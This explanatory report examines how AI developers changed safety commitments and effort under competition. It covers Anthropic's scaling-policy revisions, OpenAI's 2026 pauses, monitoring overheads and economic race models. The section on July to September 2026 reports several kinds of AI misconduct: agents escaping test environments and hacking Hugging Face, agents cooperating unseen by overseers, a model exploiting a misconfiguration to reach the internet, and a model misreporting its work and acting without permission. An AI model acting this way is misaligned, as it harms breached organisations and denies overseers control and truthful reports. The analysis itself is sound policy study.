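| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
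| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Competitive pressure is strongest in that situation, and version 3.0 doesn't commit Anthropic to a delay there. The second commitment can also easily stop applying, because it requires every relevant competitor to meet the standard. If Anthropic had four such competitors and each independently had an 80% chance of meeting it, all four would do so only 41% of the time.

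Anthropic replaced the old pledge with requirements to publish its plans and reasoning. It must keep a public roadmap of safety goals, which it says are "not hard commitments", and report on its models' risks every three to six months. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report. In the report, Anthropic must also compare its safeguards with competitors' and acknowledge when the absolute risk is high. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to loosen safeguards quietly, but they don't give anyone outside the company a veto.

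### Anthropic's reasons, and later revisions

Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

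This is the strongest evidence in these cases that competition weakened a safety rule, because the company itself gave competition as a reason. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the Wall Street Journal's similar explanation leaves a lot out but doesn't seem wrong. However, Anthropic acted before any rival had overtaken it during a pause. It wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for. It also had reasons unrelated to competition for dropping fixed lists of future safeguards, which it had found too rigid.

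Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it clarified that it could still pause when the policy didn't require it, and later that month it let the Trust request outside reviews of risk reports. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the three competitor scenarios and adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases to make its models safer, which is a statement of intent and doesn't restore the old pledge.

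The definition of "highly capable" also changed. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress has doubled or is about to, probably because AI is doing the research. The second test isn't met if AI speeds up research but other factors slow progress by the same amount. Anthropic says it wants to identify the start of a runaway acceleration, which is hard to define. But two of the three commitments apply only to highly capable models, so the definition helps determine when Anthropic has promised to delay.

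Anthropic may restore some limits on speed. In its October 2026 roadmap, it planned to have a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Anthropic also reported finishing one roadmap goal, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026). Missed goals will test the roadmap better, because Anthropic can rewrite them but has promised to try not to make them easier just because it can't meet them.

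### Do these clauses protect safety or lower the standard?

Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI's clause is more demanding because it sets conditions for weakening a safeguard, including a public announcement.

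The argument for clauses that let a developer relax its safety rules when a rival moves ahead is that stopping alone may be costly and achieve little. Suppose two developers share a market equally, and the yearly chance of a disaster would be 1% if the careful one served everybody and 5% if the careless one did. With half the customers each, the chance is 3%. If the careful developer pauses and loses all its customers to the other, the chance rises to 5%. A company might also ignore a promise that would ruin it, in which case the public learns more if the company states honestly when the promise won't apply.

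That calculation assumes that the careless developer behaves the same way with or without a competitor. If it was cutting corners mainly to keep up, and would reduce its risk to 2% once the pressure eased, the pause would make everyone safer. The length of the pause also matters, because few customers would leave over a delay of a few weeks. So Anthropic's argument is more persuasive for a long pause against a reckless rival than for a short delay to finish testing.

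Critics of Anthropic's revision, as Mowshowitz describes them, think the company broke a commitment and ask why any other developer should now make one. An unconditional pledge can put pressure on competitors by showing that at least one company is willing to accept the drawbacks. A pledge that lapses when competitors are careless puts less pressure on them, and a careless company knows that its own conduct may release its rivals from their promises. Some laws now require developers to follow their own published frameworks, which makes the exceptions in those frameworks more important.

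OpenAI and Anthropic also treat uncertainty about competitors differently. OpenAI can use its clause to relax safeguards only after confirming that a rival is less careful, while Anthropic's promises to delay apply only if it finds strong evidence about its competitors. Developers rarely know much about each other's unreleased models or internal safeguards, so uncertainty tends to keep OpenAI's requirements in place but leaves Anthropic free to continue without delay.

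Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down since it removed the pledge. In late November 2026 it said it had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January. Its chief executive called the six-week postponement a proactive step, not a response to a safety problem, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The postponement shows that Anthropic can choose to wait without its old pledge, but it came soon after the share sale, when the company could easily bear a six-week delay.

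## How quickly did developers increase safety effort after the incidents of July 2026?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name at the time, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

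The aftermath of the July 2026 incidents provides the best available evidence of how fast a frontier developer can increase its safety effort, because OpenAI later published dates for many of its changes and some figures on compute and staff time. Anthropic had similar problems that summer and gave a shorter account of its response.

### OpenAI's first month

On 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. The same day, it shut down the service its researchers used to run code during training, and later restored it with many more restrictions, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). It also stopped its most capable models from running on research machines wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet.

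After the July incidents, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, for two weeks. The pause covered only the latest models it meant to release, while smaller training runs and work on existing products continued. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, after it had ended, and didn't give its start and end dates.

In early August, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the company was slowing its testing while it improved its security (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 7 August the company said that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking ability. From that day OpenAI allowed Astra to run only in more secure research environments and required monitoring whenever the model used tools.

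OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. The length of the delay depends on when the run was due to start. If the discovery of 20 July caused the delay, it lasted at most 39 days.

Forlini calls the August announcement the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes an earlier, smaller step, in which the company suspended its employees' access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed.

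OpenAI has given two accounts of why it acted. In August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in September it presented the training pause as its response to the incident. The shutdown on 20 July came 18 days before the warning about Astra, so Astra's test results are unlikely to explain it. OpenAI imposed the restrictions on Astra because of those results, and might have done so even if nobody had attacked Hugging Face.

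### What a 20% overhead means

Forlini reports that outside experts estimated the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even $15 million is very little for a company that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure. The monitoring is probably more expensive, because OpenAI has to keep paying for it. The company said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research, but it did not give a figure.

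OpenAI put the monitoring overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model, as opposed to updating it during training. The figure is therefore not 20% of everything the company's chips do. If $m$ is the monitored inference as a share of all compute, the overhead as a share of all compute is

$$0.2 \times m.$$

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and the workloads it monitors use 30 of them. Monitoring then takes another 6 units, or 6% of the company's compute. If the company can't spare those 6 units and has to fit the monitoring into the original 30, it can use 25 for the work and 5 for monitoring, so the monitored work shrinks by a sixth.

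OpenAI didn't say what share of its total compute it was monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. At a 20% overhead, monitoring would use 1% of all compute if that share was 5%, and 10% if it was 50%. The overhead also varied substantially between workloads. If monitored inference made up more than a tenth of OpenAI's compute, monitoring used a larger share than the 1% to 2% that the Superalignment team reportedly got. Monitoring doesn't replace that team's research, since detecting misbehavior doesn't show how to build a model that behaves well.

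OpenAI expanded its monitoring within months of the attack, but the size of the increase is less clear. Before the attack, it monitored the training and internal uses it considered most dangerous. By 18 August, 29 days after it identified its agents, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. By 18 November, OpenAI said it monitored its frontier models in most internal and external settings. Wider coverage probably raised the total cost, although the 20% estimate came from research workloads and may not apply to customers' use.

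### Where the restricted compute went

For the first two and a half weeks after 20 July, OpenAI used most of its Astra-class reinforcement learning compute to test its new safety and security measures, though it was using much less compute for reinforcement learning than usual. Developers can evidently move chips to safety work within days when the chips' normal work stops.

In the week after the restrictions of 7 August, by contrast, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decrease. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute in OpenAI's analysis, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

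The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* concludes that the compute "moved rather than stopped", which is a fair reading for that week. Restricting one model left few of OpenAI's machines idle, which makes such a restriction easier to accept. But it did little to slow the company's overall research, because researchers found other uses for the chips.

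OpenAI's figures don't show how much of the compute that moved to other models went to safety research. The company said it was moving safety and alignment workloads into the more secure environments first, so some safety researchers could probably use Astra again before their colleagues could. The data cover one week and one kind of training, and a longer or wider restriction might leave more chips idle.

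### The September pause

OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) dates the incident to the same day. OpenAI therefore reacted much faster than in July, when it took a week to learn that its agents were involved.

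The second pause was broader than the first because it also covered employees' use of the most capable models. It ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the pause within days but didn't announce the restart until 23 October, three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

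During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research systems, and it fixed the weaknesses they found before training resumed. This safety work expanded at short notice with little need for new staff. The Straits Times also reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

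The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, roughly a third of the time between 20 July and 1 October. They covered different sets of work, so OpenAI did not stop all of its research for 25 days.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the safety cases

On 28 September, during the second pause, news came that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In an interview quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more often dishonest with users than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done, and was also worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI said Astra wasn't one of the models whose training it had paused.

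This set OpenAI back, but less than the headlines might suggest. OpenAI hoped to reuse the base model for further training, so it wasn't throwing away everything it had spent. It released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). If GPT-6.1 would otherwise have come out in October, customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for an upgrade.

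Sam Altman described the decision as normal business because the model wouldn't have been good for users. He may be right, since few customers want an assistant that misreports its work. If so, the decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI gives up revenue for safety. A similar decision about a dangerous model that customers liked would be stronger evidence.

Also on 28 September, the company published guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

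OpenAI restarted training three days later, while it was still working on the framework, so it seems unlikely to have had a full safety case for those runs. By 18 November, it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. Writing a safety case takes staff time for each major run, but the delay is a bigger burden if the run can't continue until the case is good enough.

### The 77% rise in safety work

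The documented workweeks that OpenAI's staff devoted to safety and alignment also rose, by 77% between January and September 2026, according to the company's November report on research acceleration. OpenAI attributes the rise to new hires and to researchers moving from other work, and says it was the largest absolute increase of any major research area.

The number of people added depends on the baseline. A 77% increase would be about 31 people if the baseline was the equivalent of 40 full-time researchers, and 231 if it was 300. OpenAI also reorganised its safety staff in July, merging its safety and research departments. Part of the rise could come from counting existing work as safety work after the merger, though there is no direct evidence that the company did so.

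Safety's share of OpenAI's research probably rose, but this is less certain. It rose only if total research workweeks grew by less than 77% over the eight months. For the share to fall, OpenAI's research organisation would have had to grow almost as fast as Anthropic, whose fivefold growth in 21 months is equivalent to adding about 85% to headcount in eight months. Safety's having the largest absolute increase doesn't prove that its share rose, because a big area can add the most work while smaller areas grow faster.

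The count also leaves out work done by AI agents. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday. If researchers used them mostly to make models more capable, safety's share of all work could have fallen even as its share of human work rose.

Some of the 77% increase came before the attack, so it can't all be a response. If safety work had grown at a constant rate over the eight months, it would have grown by 7.4% a month, and about 31% of the increase would have come in August and September. OpenAI says growth "picked up significantly" after July, which would imply a larger share in those two months. If safety work grew by only 3% a month through July, for example, about three quarters of the increase came in August and September.

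| Monthly growth, January to July | Monthly growth, July to September | Part of the rise that came after July |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4% | 7.4% | 31% |
| 5% | 15% | 56% |
| 3% | 22% | 75% |

A sudden increase in safety effort in August and September would probably have come mostly from transfers, because OpenAI had taken about two months to fill even a single senior vacancy. Such an increase is much faster than the growth of Google DeepMind's safety team in 2023 and 2024, and it suggests that a large developer can increase the hours spent on safety within a couple of months if it is willing to move researchers from other projects. But the transferred researchers probably couldn't match the experience of the safety leaders OpenAI lost that summer.

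### Anthropic's response

In August, Anthropic argued that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. The Next Web reported that it cited a 186-page risk report. A day after OpenAI announced its pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause.

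On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, halted cyber evaluations run with outside parties, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. By the next day, it had resumed most of the paused activity under new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

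Anthropic's pause, which lasted several weeks and had mostly ended by 1 September, probably overlapped with its statements that it didn't need one. The two are compatible, because the statements were about its most capable models and the pause affected particular environments and tests. But anyone who had heard only the earlier statements would have thought Anthropic was carrying on much as before.

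The 150 engineers were nearly 3% of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees. Their pay was very small compared with the company's revenue, so the main sacrifice was the product work they stopped doing. Some of them may not have moved to safety work, because reliability work is largely about keeping a service running and privacy work is largely about protecting customers' data. If a third of them went to security, the gain for safety effort would be closer to 50 people than 150.

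Moving engineers at Anthropic, as at OpenAI, probably strengthened security faster than it helped alignment research. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had also built a tool that automatically blocks a model's apparent attempts to escape a test.

### Days from the attack to each change

The table gives the number of days from 13 July, when the attack on Hugging Face ended, to each change. Where a company reported a change only after making it, the number is an upper limit.

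| Date in 2026 | Days after the attack | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | 7 | OpenAI shuts down and then restricts its training service |
| 7 August | 25 | OpenAI restricts Astra to more secure environments |
| By 18 August | 36 at most | OpenAI completes a two-week training pause and expands monitoring |
| By 31 August | 49 at most | Anthropic pauses some training environments and moves about 150 engineers |
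| 20 September | 69 | OpenAI begins its second pause |
| By 28 September | 77 at most | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |
| By 18 November | 128 at most | OpenAI introduces safety cases and a safety review before each stage |

Stopping work was the fastest response, because a company needs no new staff or tools to do it. Expanding the monitoring took up to a month, and the new review procedures may have taken up to four months. The later changes on the list had separate causes, so the 69-day figure doesn't measure how long OpenAI needs to pause work.

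Anthropic's response time may be better measured from its own incidents than from the attack on Hugging Face. Its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, and it disclosed this on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic described its changes 32 days after that disclosure, but at least four months after the earliest incident. Both companies took longer to notice the problem than to respond to it. OpenAI's staff said in August that its agents had been cooperating for months before the attack, apparently without the company's knowledge.

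### What made the increase easier

OpenAI and Anthropic could both afford the changes because investors were still willing to fund them and the direct costs were small. OpenAI doesn't expect to be profitable before 2030, and it was absorbing the cost of the monitoring while it prepared to sell shares. Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast, but it made an operating loss in the third quarter. An attack just before a share sale also threatens a company's value, which gives executives a financial reason to prevent another one.

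Legal pressure probably mattered more for the later changes than for the first ones. California sued OpenAI in November, long after the two pauses, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links the company's new outside assessments to a White House agreement signed at the end of September. OpenAI may have expected lawsuits from the start, but the 20 July shutdown is easier to explain as an attempt to stop a dangerous system. OpenAI's safety framework also called for stronger safeguards once Astra might be at the Critical level.

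Similar incidents at rivals may have made it easier to slow down. Anthropic and Meta had reported similar escapes in their own tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute had also recorded 19 unauthorised actions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. When all the leading companies have the same problem, a developer that pauses is less likely to look more careless than its rivals and can hope they will slow down too.

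That hope was weak in August, when Anthropic was saying it had no need to pause. In September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's second pause. Mowshowitz thought the model put Anthropic clearly ahead at the high end, and he suggested that Anthropic could use its lead to hold back its next releases. OpenAI continued its pause and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even though OpenAI was arguably behind. So competition doesn't always stop a company from raising its safety effort, at least when the delay lasts only weeks and the danger has just become obvious.

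### Has it lasted?

By late November, both of OpenAI's pauses had ended, but the monitoring and safety reviews remained. OpenAI said its new requirements were slowing releases, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, and started offering a version of GPT-6.2 Sol in ChatGPT less than a week later. Neither company had announced a general halt, although Exame reports that employees at both were discussing whether to keep some future models internal.

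David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, resigned and published a critical essay in October. He wrote that OpenAI wasn't taking enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", according to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Both accounts can be true, since a company can stop after an incident and still leave too little time for safety between launches. Robinson's role gives his view weight, but it is one person's judgement and doesn't measure how much safety effort changed.

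Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that works on AI safety, told Axios in August that OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but that how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. The monitoring will probably last longest, because OpenAI requires it for certain workloads and would have to change that rule to remove it. The extra staff time is easier to lose, because researchers who moved to safety in August can return to their old projects just as quickly. OpenAI's published count of their workweeks stops in September.

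## What do models of AI races say about safety effort that can be changed quickly?

Race models, in which competing developers choose between speed and safety, can help predict when a developer would want to move researchers from safety work back to their old projects. Most of these models either make a developer's choice permanent or let the developer change course at any moment, whereas real developers are somewhere in between.

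### A leader only as safe as its lead allows

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

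A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team wins safely, a losing team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team with $e = 0$ doesn't care who wins, while a team with $e = 1$ considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by $D$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below $s - D$. Winning is then worth almost $s - D$ to the second team, while losing is worth $(1 - e)s$. It will therefore overtake if

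$$s - D > (1 - e)s, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad s > \frac{D}{e}.$$

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of $s = D/e$, or full safety if its lead $D$ is at least $e$. With $e = 1$, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

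A leader can be safer if its rivals mind less about losing. With enmity of $e = 0.5$, the same lead of 0.1 would allow a safety level of 0.2. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies this to a promise by developers to give away part of any extremely large profits. If the winner gives half of the prize to causes that every team values as much as winning, this in effect halves enmity and doubles the leader's safety level. The promise takes effect only if every developer joins, and the winner then has to keep it.

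In this model, disaster is more likely when teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose two teams with $e = 1$ have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead, and the average chance of disaster is 67%. The informed leader is safer than the uninformed one only when its lead exceeds 0.5, which happens in a quarter of races. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80% without this information and 83% with it.

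The uninformed teams resemble a developer that sets its safety level in advance and doesn't change it when a rival gets closer. So in this model, being able to adjust safety in response to news about a rival does harm on average. But the model makes cutting safety unusually tempting, because the slightest advantage decides the race, whereas real developers can share a market.

### When the leader can't cut safety quickly

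Armstrong and colleagues put no limit on how fast a team can change its safety level. They calculate the safety levels the teams end up with, and mention that in a longer race each team might reach its level through a "ratchet effect" of small cuts. The illustration below, which isn't in their paper, adds a limit on how fast teams can change their safety levels.

Suppose $e = 1$ and the leader can lower its safety by at most 0.05 per period, while its rival can choose any level immediately. The lead has just shrunk from 0.3 to 0.1, so the leader wants to cut its safety from 0.3 to 0.1, but it can only reach 0.25. The rival can win with any safety level below 0.15, and it chooses one just under that. The winner's safety level is therefore higher than the 0.1 a flexible leader would have chosen, but the leader loses the race.

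This depends on when the race ends.

| Periods since the lead shrank | Leader's lowest possible safety | Rival can win with safety just under |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.10 | It can't win |

If the race ends in the third period, the rival has to cut its safety almost to 0.05 to win. The winning system is then more dangerous than if the leader had been flexible. A leader that refused to cut at all would lose to a rival with safety just under 0.2, no matter when the race ended.

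The outcome also depends on whether the rival can raise its safety. When the lead was 0.3, the rival's safety level was zero, since otherwise the leader could have been safer than 0.3 and still won. If the rival can add only 0.05 per period, it wins in the first period with a safety level of 0.05, half what a flexible leader's would have been. Safety teams are slow to rebuild, so real companies may be closer to this case than to one in which the rival can restore its safety at once.

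A leader that expects its lead to shrink might also cut safety effort early. To reach an effort of 0.1 in the first period after its lead shrinks, it would need to be at 0.15 already, while its lead was still 0.3. A company that can't cut quickly may therefore keep its safety effort low as a precaution, even when it is well ahead. Slow adjustment protects safety most reliably when the lead shrinks unexpectedly and the race ends soon afterwards.

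### Choosing once, or changing speed at any time

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that each decide once how to divide a fixed amount of resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

More resources per company always bring the technology sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of competitors. With few competitors, extra resources can make development safer because companies spend some of them on safety. Above a critical number, companies keep racing even though they expect that reaching the goal will do them more harm than good. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, they do so because a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken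 part, so it might as well compete and hope to win.

In this model, a company that convincingly commits to more safety should cause its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. The model of Armstrong and colleagues can illustrate why such a commitment has to be hard to reverse. Suppose $e = 0.5$ and the lead is 0.1. If both teams can adjust freely, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.2, an outcome worth 0.2 to the leader and 0.1 to its rival.

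If the leader binds itself to full safety, the rival wins with a safety level just under 0.9. The outcome is worth almost 0.9 to the rival and almost 0.45 to the former leader, so both do better than before, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to about 10%. But if the leader can still change its safety level, it will cut it to slightly below 1 and win. The rival will then cut its own, and the two will keep cutting until they are back at 0.2. With $e = 1$ the leader would never make the commitment, because losing is worth nothing to it.

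Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can lead competing companies to deploy AI too early, but that they may also wait too long so that they can learn from a rival's experiments.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed whenever they like, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold rises steadily at a fraction $g$ of full speed, whatever the companies do. There is no danger while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. Whenever it is above the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

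The companies can "pace" by advancing together no faster than the threshold. Suppose that the risk above the threshold is a constant $\lambda$ per year, and that profits would grow at a yearly rate $k$ if both companies went at full speed. Pacing is then better for both than racing when

$$\lambda > (1 - g)k.$$

If racing would make profits grow by 10% a year and the threshold rises at half speed, racing adds five percentage points of growth. Both companies would then be better off pacing if the yearly risk of disaster were above 5%.

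That comparison doesn't guarantee that the companies will pace, because each might do even better by getting ahead alone. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, situations in which neither company gains by changing its strategy on its own. When the risk is low, both companies race. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and continuous racing no longer is. In between, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Faster progress on safety makes pacing more likely, but is never enough on its own to rule out racing.

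Pacing also requires the companies to see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where a company's internal capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them. The longer they stay hidden, the bigger the lead the company can build before its rival can react. If the threshold rises at half of full speed and capabilities stay hidden for six months, a company that secretly raced could gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. Real companies do reveal their speed late, as OpenAI did when it restarted training in October 2026.

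Information has opposite effects in the two models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can use it to work out how much safety it has to give up, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, a company can use it to respond before its rival gets far ahead. A company that sees a rival speed up but needs months to respond would probably have the same problem as one that can't see it. Being able to change speed quickly could therefore support restraint, as long as each company can see what the other is doing.

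The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model choose only their speed. They can't raise the safety threshold by moving staff or chips to safety research, so the model is a better guide to pauses, such as OpenAI's, than to how companies staff their safety teams.

### Should customers or capability research give up the compute?

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking extra compute for safety from customers with taking it from capability research, the work of making models more powerful. Gan models one developer under a regulator that limits how much service customers lose and how long any advance can be delayed.

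In the basic scenario, 50% of compute goes to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. It takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of losing control of AI on the way. The chance of catastrophe is

$$P = 1 - e^{-H},$$

where $H$ is the danger added up over the whole period. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later danger. The returns diminish, though, and doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% makes this knowledge grow only about a fifth faster.

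Extra safety compute produces the same knowledge whether it comes from capability research or from customers, but taking it from capability research also slows progress, which gives that knowledge more time to accumulate. In the main case, this makes the reduction in danger 25% larger. However, customers have to wait longer for the finished technology and for the chips that capability research will no longer need. Which source has the smaller drawbacks therefore depends on whether customers could use those chips.

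The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of compute to safety when safety gets 14.8%. Gan measures the downside in units of lost service to customers.

| Source of the compute | Cost | Reduction in $H$ | Reduction per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.39 | 0.033 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed chips later | 0.66 | 0.041 | 0.062 |
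| Capability research, if customers can't use them | 0.37 | 0.041 | 0.111 |

Compute for safety should come from serving customers if customers could eventually use more than 63.5% of all compute. Below that, some should come from capability research too. The best source also changes if capability research starts with more than 64% of compute. Gan thinks Anthropic is above this 64% threshold, because at least 73% of its compute spending in 2026 went to things other than serving paying customers. But that 73% includes safety research and employees' own use of Claude, so capability research may have received less than 64%.

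If the extra safety work is done early, using compute taken from customers, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. In an alternative scenario that starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Early work is worth more because it reduces the danger at every later stage, and because customers lose less from each chip taken before the models have improved. This would favour a developer that can move compute to safety quickly, before its models become much more capable. The conclusion could reverse if more capable models made safety research more than three times as productive over the 18 months.

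### The cost of committing to a fixed share

Gan also finds that, among the rules Gan tested, little is lost by fixing the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless safety work also speeds up capability research. In that case, customers may lose more or less from the commitment than the regulator expected, and waiting for better information is more valuable.

This gives limited support for early commitments. Gan compares a constant share chosen early with one chosen after learning how safety research works. Neither can change once chosen, so the small difference between them measures what is lost by deciding early. It doesn't measure the benefit of being able to change the share later. Still, a constant share grows with the developer's compute, unlike the fixed amount in OpenAI's 2023 pledge.

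Gan's numbers are illustrative and come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group judged that a strict safety regime would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this cut as the effect of a 12-month pause and infers from it how productive safety research must be. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as that, taking compute from capability research would reduce the danger less than taking it from customers.

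The regulator in the model can also see how the developer uses every chip and can enforce the shares. The developer has no goals of its own, and the model uses a maximum delay of 12 months instead of a rival. Gan's results are therefore more useful for identifying what a sensible commitment would depend on than for choosing a percentage.

### How much of the hurry comes from competition?

A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), adds competitors to the same scenario. Three developers each choose how much compute to put into capability research, while safety's share stays at 5%. When they race, they reach the end of the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. When they follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4%.

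The difference arises because each developer hopes to win a commercial prize by arriving first, and because each ignores the share of the danger that falls on its rivals. Gan separates these two causes by calculating how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a developer would accept it. At the racing speed, one more month would reduce $H$ by 0.083. If nobody could win a prize, a developer would slow down for any reduction above 0.0075, because it discounts the future by 0.25% a month and counts only a third of the danger it adds. The remaining 0.0755, or 91% of the 0.083, comes from the contest for the prize.

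Gan attributes the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule to two causes, the contest and developers ignoring two thirds of the danger. The contest's share of the gap depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes over 90% of the gap. Its share is smaller if the other cause is removed first, because developers that ignore much of the danger respond more strongly to any reward for speed. The contest's average share over both orders is 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

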